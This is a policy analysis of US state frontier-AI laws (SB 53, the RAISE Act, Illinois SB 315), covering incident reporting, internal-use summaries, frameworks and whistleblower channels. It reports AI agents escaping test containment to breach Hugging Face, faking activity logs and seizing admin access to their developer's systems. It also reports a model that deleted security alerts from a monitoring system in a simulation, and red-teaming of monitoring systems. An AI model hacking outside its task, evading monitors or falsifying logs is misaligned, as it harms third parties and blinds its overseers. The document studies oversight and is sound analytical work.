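In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. By early September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the breach. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Around the same time, he said his team was also "looking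 very closely" at Anthropic, Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026).

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit seeks civil penalties and a court order against such conduct.

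The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The omission is consistent with Cal OES's view that OpenAI owed no report. The complaint could still rely on SB 53, though, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that violate other statutes.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". The case is at an early stage, and Bonta has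 not yet proved his allegations.

California got the figure of more than 80 losses of control through this investigation, months after the breach. The investigation began because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and both companies had disclosed it publicly. If the models had breached a company with weaker security, or one that preferred to keep quiet, the state might never have investigated.

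### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the breach

Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes the earlier bill would have covered the breach, because there were several ways to trigger it.

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. It would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and to be able to shut the model down. Eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to reject the bill, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

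The bill's incident definition appears in the California Assembly's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis from June of that year. An incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways, two of which fit the breach:

- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

OpenAI's staff had asked the models to hack, but not to attack another company, and the controls meant to contain the models failed. The reporting trigger did not require anyone to be hurt first.

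The remaining issue is whether the breach increased the risk of a critical harm. The June text set the damage figure at $500 million, half of SB 53's, for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for serious crimes committed autonomously by a model. OpenAI could have argued that the breach only revealed an existing danger. That reading seems strained because it would exclude almost any incident in which a model's behavior exposes what it can do.

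Wiener is therefore probably right about the June version, though legislators amended the bill again before Newsom vetoed it. His argument is stronger than any argument for coverage under SB 53, but it still depends on a developer's judgment about risk.

Covering this breach would not have brought news of it sooner. Under the June text, developers had 72 hours from learning of an incident to report it, so a report could have arrived as late as 24 July, three days after OpenAI's public statement. The benefit would have come from reports of incidents that companies did not publicize. For example, if OpenAI understood in May that its agents had hijacked a German website, a report then could have warned the state well before the attack on Hugging Face.

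The bill would also have given the state a source of information besides the developer. According to a California Legislature summary, a later version required yearly independent audits from January 2026 and let the attorney general see the unredacted reports on request. The auditors would not have needed OpenAI's permission to examine whether it was following the law.

Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret their opposition. Khanna said regulation belongs at the federal level.

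### Proposals to widen the trigger

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

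The Hugging Face breach would meet this definition, and the word "could" means that a report would not have to wait for an injury. The main gap in SB 53 was the injury requirement in its loss-of-control clause, not the stage of development. OpenAI owed no report under that clause because nobody was hurt, and it would have owed none if the model had been on public sale. The law already applies to anyone who has begun training a frontier model, and its incident clauses make no exception for unreleased ones.

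OpenAI's definition would also exclude incidents with no outside victim. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI's experimental agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Agents with that access might be able to interfere with the company's safeguards, yet no third party's information would be at risk.

| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | OpenAI's proposed definition | SB 1047, June 2024 text |
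|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Only if the deception clause applies | Covered | Probably covered |
| Agents gain control of the developer's own systems, nobody hurt | Only if the deception clause applies | Not covered | Covered if it increases the risk of critical harm |
| A person steals model weights, nobody hurt | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it increases the risk of critical harm |

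A developer could monitor its models closely and still report nothing to the state, so an amendment would have to connect OpenAI's definition to the duty to notify Cal OES.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and its change of position drew some suspicion. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said that expensive monitoring rules could protect established developers from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Legislators could address much of his objection by applying the monitoring rules only to large frontier developers, while requiring every frontier developer to report the incidents it finds.

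California's legislature has concentrated on other measures. On 31 August it approved SB 813, a bill on independent safety assessments, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). In a September order, Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on expanded incident reporting, but such an order cannot change the statute.

On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). KTVU's description does not mention widening the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature had not amended that definition as of that date, so a developer would have the same argument for not reporting a repeat of the Hugging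 Face breach.

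## Confidential summaries of risk from models used inside companies

Large frontier developers must also send each state a confidential summary of the risks from using their own models inside the company. They must do so even if nobody is hurt, no model deceives anyone and no product goes on sale, so the summary comes closer than anything else in either law to an early warning. A developer can use a new model for its own coding and research long before selling it, and may never sell it. OpenAI, for example, never planned to release the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face breach. Transparency reports do not cover models used only internally, because both laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party.

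METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate that breach, has long argued for looking inside companies. In a January 2025 post listed in its *Updates*, METR called pre-release testing an inadequate framework for managing AI risk.

### The duty and its schedule

One sentence of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The developer must send the summary every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies and communicates to the office in writing.

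New York copied the sentence but changed who controls the timing. Under the New York State Senate's text, a developer can only request a different schedule, and the DFS office must agree to it. If they cannot agree, the three-month interval presumably stands.

California's only limit on a developer's filing schedule is that it be "reasonable." The law sets no maximum interval and gives Cal OES no power to approve or reject a schedule. A developer would struggle to defend filing every two years when the default is every three months, but filing every six months might well count as reasonable.

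New York's veto could determine how often both states receive summaries, since a company that has written a quarterly summary for one office can easily send it to the other. The DFS office could also use the veto to bargain, for example by accepting a longer interval on condition that the developer sends an extra summary whenever a much stronger model enters internal use.

California's sentence ends with the words "with written updates, as appropriate", which New York kept. They probably refer to changes in the filing schedule, though an optimistic reader could take them to require developers to report changes in risk between filings. In either case, the developer would be the first to judge what is appropriate.

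### Whether a developer has to assess anything

On its own, the sentence requires developers to summarize assessments but not to make them. A company that made no assessments during a quarter would have nothing to summarize, and neither law requires it to tell the state that. An official who receives no summary can't tell whether the company made no assessments or failed to submit a required summary.

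The obligation to assess risk comes from the rules on frontier AI frameworks, which large developers must publish and follow. A framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". If a developer commits in its framework to an assessment before every such decision, it breaks the law by skipping one.

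Developers must in practice do some assessment, but they decide how often and how thoroughly. If a developer's framework commits it to one assessment a year, the state may get only one informative summary a year, however often the developer files. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could give a model to fifty researchers for two months and call that limited use. New York requires frameworks to describe these practices "in detail", which makes a vague commitment harder to defend but sets no minimum.

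The laws also don't define "internal use." Both list development, storage, use and deployment separately in their definitions of catastrophic risk, which suggests that use does not include training and testing. Under that reading, a summary could leave out the kind of risk that OpenAI ran in July, when its models escaped from a test. A broader reading seems to fit the whole provision better, because testing a model means running it, and a model can evade control during a test as easily as during ordinary work.

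The words "any assessment" may help the state, because they are not limited to the developer's own assessments. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had reported a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Companies rely on such systems to catch models that try to get around oversight, so a developer with such a report arguably has to summarize it.

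### What a summary must contain

Neither law specifies what a summary must contain. By contrast, a report of a critical safety incident has to cover four items, and a large developer's transparency report must give the results of its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. For internal use, a one-paragraph summary stating that the company had assessed its models and found the risk low might be enough. New York can fine a large developer that fails to transmit a "compliant document", but without a list of required contents, the state would struggle to prove that a short summary does not comply.

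The main constraint on these summaries is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban covers confidential statements as well as public ones, so a developer whose assessment found a serious danger could not legally tell Cal OES that the danger was small. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, which probably leaves developers considerable room to summarize optimistically.

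The provisions that create this channel do not let either office demand the full assessment. Developers must keep unredacted information for five years only if they redacted a published document, so this rule does not preserve the assessment behind a confidential summary. New York officials will at least know whom to ask, because each large developer must name three contacts for inquiries. The DFS office might also use its rulemaking authority to prescribe what a summary contains. California's attorney general can subpoena documents, but his dispute with OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach suggests that a company may resist for months.

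A short summary would be less dangerous if leaked than a full assessment of an unreleased model, which might explain how to misuse the model or how the company built it. Both laws restrict who inside the state offices may read even the summaries. But a summary can leave out instructions for misuse and technical secrets and still state the result, the evidence for it and how confident the company is.

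### A stronger model arrives the day after a filing

Suppose a developer files its summary on 31 March 2027 and gives its staff a much stronger model on 1 April. How soon the state learns of the new model's risk depends on when the developer assesses the model and how often it files summaries.

| Assessment finished | Filing schedule | Summary reaches the state | Time since internal use began |
|---|---|---|---|
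| Late March | Every three months | 31 March | One day before |
| 1 April | Every three months | 30 June | 90 days |
| July | Every three months | 30 September | 182 days |
| 1 April | Every six months | 30 September | 182 days |

A careful developer would assess the model in March, before putting it into wide use, and include the result in that month's summary. But if it finished the assessment a day too late for that filing, it could wait 90 days to report the result without missing a deadline. The developer could choose the six-month schedule on its own in California but would need the DFS office's consent in New York.

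Public disclosure might even come before the summary. If the developer released the model on 15 May, its public transparency report would appear 46 days before the June summary. The confidential summaries give the earliest warning only about models that a company has not released by the next filing date.

Legislators could remove most of this delay by requiring a summary within, say, 15 days after extensive internal use begins. A developer that had followed a sound framework would already have the assessment, so the extra work would be small.

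### Filings since January 2026

A developer that has followed the default schedule since SB 53 took effect would have filed about three summaries by early December 2026. On the web page for its reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES invites developers to submit periodic summaries and quotes the clause on schedules. The page does not give the number of filings, the names of the companies that filed or the schedules they have chosen.

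California's annual reports may not show how many internal-use summaries the state has received. From January 2027, Cal OES must report anonymized information about critical safety incidents, but it has no duty to count the summaries. New York's reports, which begin a year later, must also include any information the DFS office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could use that clause to publish the number of summaries it had received.

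### What METR found inside Anthropic

A 2026 review of Anthropic gives some idea of what a good summary should reveal. Anthropic invited METR to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, staffing data, employee surveys and figures on computing power over 11 weeks. It also interviewed about 15 employees, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

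METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A computer can grade the results of these tasks, so the finding may not extend to messier work. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

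The estimate is uncertain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, those scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. That figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish.

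Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could claim that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate, but that data from internal models made this claim untenable. A state office that read only release documents could miss the acceleration, whereas an internal-use summary could show it if the developer included the right facts. One of the most useful facts would be the date each model became available to most employees, which METR used to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

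At twice the earlier pace, the 90-day wait in the example above covers about as much progress as six months did before.

### What Anthropic's August report left out

Anthropic said in a public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. A private version, shared with METR, had a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

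The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. The company crosses it if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress with AI's help, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not.

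An internal-use summary could therefore be accurate and still omit the acceleration of research. Faster research is not one of the kinds of incident in the definition of catastrophic risk, though it could soon produce a model capable of all of them. If a developer's framework lists research acceleration as a danger threshold, the developer would have a harder time arguing that its measurements of that acceleration are not assessments of catastrophic risk.

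Even a developer that did mention the acceleration could copy Anthropic's public wording, "less than a factor of 2". That wording was consistent with the company's central estimate, so the ban on misleading statements would probably not prohibit it. But an official would draw a different conclusion from "about 1.97, and possibly above 2". Outsiders cannot tell which version, if either, Anthropic gave Cal OES. The company may have been more candid with the state than with the public.

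A summary is also only as reliable as the assessment behind it. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research. METR criticized Anthropic's use of an employee survey, including its sample size and the framing of its questions. A state office that received only the conclusion could not have found those faults.

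### How the acceleration became public

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and US securities law requires companies doing so to disclose material risks to investors. In its original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic admitted that this had already happened in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November.

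On 10 November, Anthropic filed a second amendment stating that it had met the threshold. The company attributed this to its general pace of progress and its expectations of future models, not to observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

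| Date in 2026 | Document | Account of the acceleration | Why the document exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Less than a factor of two | Anthropic's own safety policy |
| August | Private risk report | Just below two, plausibly above | Anthropic's own safety policy |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About two | Anthropic's invitation |
| 10 November | Second amendment to share filing | Threshold met, based on expectations | Securities law |

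None of these disclosures came through SB 53. California could have learned of the private estimate from a candid summary filed on 30 September, 36 days before METR published its findings. New York's law was not yet in force.

Neither of the November routes is dependable. Anthropic could have refused to admit METR, and it kept the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other AI developers. That reason is weaker for a confidential filing, which competitors cannot read, so a state office could in principle receive much of what the public did not, but neither law requires developers to send it.

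Anthropic made the securities filing because it decided to sell shares. A developer that stays private and raises no money from the public would not have to make one. The filing is meant to inform investors, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify in it which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could give federal officials the unredacted evidence without their having to wait for a state to ask for it.

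## Published safety frameworks, transparency reports and outside audits

California and New York require developers to publish frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports. Federal officials can read these documents without a subpoena and without relying on a company, an employee or a state official to pass information on, but developers control much of what they contain.

### The ten subjects of a framework

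Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally;
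5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. securing the weights of unreleased models against tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes;
10. managing risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

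New York and Illinois have adopted substantially the same core requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

California's law lists the subjects a safety framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about each. It doesn't define how much help with a pathogen makes a model dangerous, and no official has to approve the framework. A developer could arguably meet the requirement to address outside assessment by stating that it never hires outside assessors.

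The sixth subject also gives developers some control over when they must publish a transparency report. They must publish a new one for a "substantially modified" model, but their own frameworks describe how they decide which modifications are substantial. If a routine update made a model much better at hacking, a developer with a narrow definition of "substantial" might not have to publish a new report.

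A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require it to publish the change before applying it. Suppose a new model crosses a danger threshold on 1 March 2027. The developer could raise the threshold that day, release the model and publish the change on 31 March. Readers could then compare the two versions and judge the justification, but the model would already have been available for a month.

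Officials can learn from a framework which tests a company says it runs and which results the company would consider dangerous. They have to look in the transparency reports for the results themselves.

### What a transparency report contains

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to include only seven basic facts in its report: its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these has to address the model's dangers. A small company could release the most capable hacking model in the world with a report that lists only "software engineering" as an intended use.

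A large developer must add summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

It can include all of this in a system card, the longer technical document that many AI companies publish with a new model.

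The transparency report is due before or at deployment, so a company that publishes it an hour before launch meets the deadline. Using a model internally does not count as deployment, nor does giving outsiders access primarily to develop or evaluate it.

The exception for evaluation is sensible, since a duty to publish first would discourage companies from inviting testers in early. But the phrase "primary purpose" is somewhat open to interpretation. A company could give an unreleased model to fifty business customers and call it a trial to collect feedback. That would be hard to defend if the customers were paying for the model and relying on it in their daily work.

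For an official who wants time to prepare, the main weakness of the public documents is their timing, because a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it.

### Redactions and false statements

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

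Large developers only have to publish summaries of their assessments, so they can often leave out sensitive material instead of redacting it. Readers may then not know that anything is missing, and the developer has no redaction to explain and, arguably, no unredacted version to keep. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes its account of the model's cybersecurity safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, which contained details unsuitable for disclosure.

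The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers both these documents and the confidential summaries. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The exemption for good-faith statements requires that the statement also be reasonable, so it would not protect an honest but careless statement.

This exemption covers only statements. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, with no exception for good faith. A company that broke a promise by honest mistake might therefore be excused for saying it had kept the promise but still be liable for breaking it.

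### What OpenAI published about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's danger thresholds. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was this capable but could not rule it out.

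One of its tests used simulated computer networks. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 attempts. Its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed eight, and the best earlier model in the comparison completed nine. In one scenario, the new model set off too many alarms to finish the task. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI fixed the flaw that had exposed the key, and the model kept trying similar methods without success.

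The card also reports results from outside testers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research tasks than earlier models or human experts, although it rarely acted deceptively. The UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way to defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests.

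A public document can reveal a sudden jump in capability. Readers of this card could learn in February that an OpenAI model had erased evidence of its own intrusion in a simulation. Five months later, the company's models broke into Hugging Face and faked parts of their activity logs. Hacking was the model's assigned task in the simulation, so the result did not show that the breach would happen, but it was a reason to watch OpenAI's tests closely.

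SB 53 would have allowed much less detail, because it sets no minimum for the summaries. A company that wanted to reveal less could probably have reported in a few paragraphs that the model might have reached High and that safeguards were in place.

Some federal officials had warning of the model's hacking abilities before the card was published. Under a voluntary arrangement, OpenAI had given early access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours of work.

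### The Midas Project's complaint

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning model behavior that the developer does not intend, in models with High cybersecurity capability. The safeguards were meant to stop these models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had classified the model as High and released it, apparently without those safeguards.

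OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. OpenAI's system card says the company had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every internal deployment of a High model needed the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

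Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

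OpenAI's argument about the wording is the weaker part of its defense. SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it has published, and readers cannot see what the company privately meant. If a company could decide what a promise meant once it became inconvenient, the duty to comply would have little force. A court might read an unclear promise against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts, but it might also hesitate to penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule.

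The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The card also says the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", which is in tension with the company's defense. But the model failed the hardest scenarios for evading detection and solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning multi-stage attacks. It may be more autonomous than earlier models but still not autonomous enough to escape or carry out a campaign of sabotage.

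If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI's card makes it hard to argue that they were in place. The company was monitoring internal use of the model only asynchronously, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

The 30-day rule applied only if the "in conjunction with" reading OpenAI gave in the card changed what the framework required, rather than clarifying it. In that case, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework with a justification, by 7 March if the change dated from the card's release. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions but gave no date.

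The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The caption of Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI does not cite SB 53.

The complaint shows how public documents can help even when regulators are silent. A small outside group compared OpenAI's promise with its account of a release and identified a possible violation in less than a week. It could not have done so if OpenAI had sent both documents to a state office in confidence. But the group had only OpenAI's own description of its safeguards and tests, and it had no right to check either.

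### The argument over disclosure

Supporters of the state laws generally present disclosure as a first step. John Bailey compares the California, New York and Illinois laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and argues that it holds developers to safety commitments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes disclosure as a source of information for later policy.

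The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues explains why a legislature might begin this way. Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but serious harm may occur while the legislature waits for proof. Developers also have much of the expertise needed to design good tests. The report describes how detailed a framework should be as an open question that California must settle as it implements the law. One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic, so both the state and a developer have someone who has thought about the problem.

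The main objection is that developers write the standard the state judges them by. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed.

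This arrangement can also penalize companies for making specific commitments. OpenAI faced a complaint because its framework tied a fairly specific safeguard to a specific threshold. It would have been much harder to accuse a company that had promised only "appropriate measures."

Disclosure still has value. Before SB 53, a company could abandon a voluntary safety policy without breaking any law specific to AI safety. Now it must follow its published framework or publish a change and defend it. Legislators who start with disclosure could still write a stricter law. They could let developers choose their tests but require them to define thresholds precisely enough for an outsider to apply. They could also prevent a weakened framework from taking effect until the developer has published it, so that a company could not lower its standard on the day a model fails to meet it.

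### Annual audits in Illinois

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an independent party to check whether a developer's documents are true. Advocates sought mandatory audits in both states, but the provisions did not make it into either law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law requires each large frontier developer to have an independent third party audit its compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

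| Requirement | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of audit reports. MultiState points out that the delay gives auditors about a year and a half from the bill's passage to develop the expertise they need.

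Most of the other provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers will have to report critical safety incidents by the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines as in New York. The reports go to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. Illinois will become a third state that receives prompt notice of incidents, but it will probably not learn of many that California and New York miss, because its law closely follows their definitions.

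The audits could matter well beyond Illinois. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as companies did with European privacy law. Federal officials could read published audit reports like anyone else. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

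California, New York and Illinois can all let developers meet certain duties by following a designated federal standard. Illinois allows this only if the standard requires audits at least as rigorous as its own.

An auditor could have settled part of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by examining which safeguards OpenAI used internally and how it tested the model's autonomy, but would still have had to interpret the same ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework. Annual audits make the public documents more trustworthy, but they are slow. If a developer released a model in February and the auditor reported the following January, officials would learn of a broken promise 11 months later, perhaps after the company had replaced the model.

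### California's SB 813

In a separate step toward outside assessment, Newsom signed California's SB 813, a bill on "independent verification organizations", on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The bill, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, had stalled in committee in May 2025, but he revived it in January 2026. It passed the Assembly 67 to 6, and no senator opposed the final version.

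The law adds a chapter to California's Government Code and does not amend SB 53, which is in the Business and Professions Code. SB 53's requirements on outside assessors are therefore unchanged. Even if California approves competent verification organizations, SB 53 does not require developers to hire one.

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. A supply of credible assessment organizations would help, and would also make it easier for legislators to require audits later. Congress may need these organizations too. According to Dunne, a bipartisan draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have CAISI license them to audit large developers.

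## Whistleblower channels for AI company employees

Developers write the reports and documents that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, so officials mostly see what a company has decided to tell them. An employee can tell officials what the company left out. SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code, beginning at section 1107, that limits what a frontier developer of any size may do to silence or punish an employee who reports. The chapter doesn't require anyone to report.

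### Who may report, and to whom

The protections apply to a "covered employee". The law, as AGORA reproduces it, defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of the following:

- what the developer is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, because of a catastrophic risk;
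- the developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, reports or honest statements.

The employee may take this information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee does not have to tell the company first. The company may not retaliate or use a policy or contract to prevent the disclosure.

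SB 53 does not define "federal authority". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, CAISI and the FBI would seem to qualify, but a member of Congress may not. Luskin (2025) raises the same doubt in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* and adds that "Attorney General" could mean either the California or the US attorney general. The second ambiguity matters little, because the US attorney general is a federal authority anyway.

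Cal OES is missing from the list, although it receives the companies' own reports. A covered employee who warned Cal OES or the press about a danger that involved no legal violation would have no protection under the new chapter.

An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a risk is foreseeable and material, a standard that LawAI considers friendly to whistleblowers. Luskin somewhat overstates the burden in arguing that whistleblowers would have to show more than a good-faith belief. But the belief has to be about harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count, and worries that employees who cannot estimate the harm will stay quiet.

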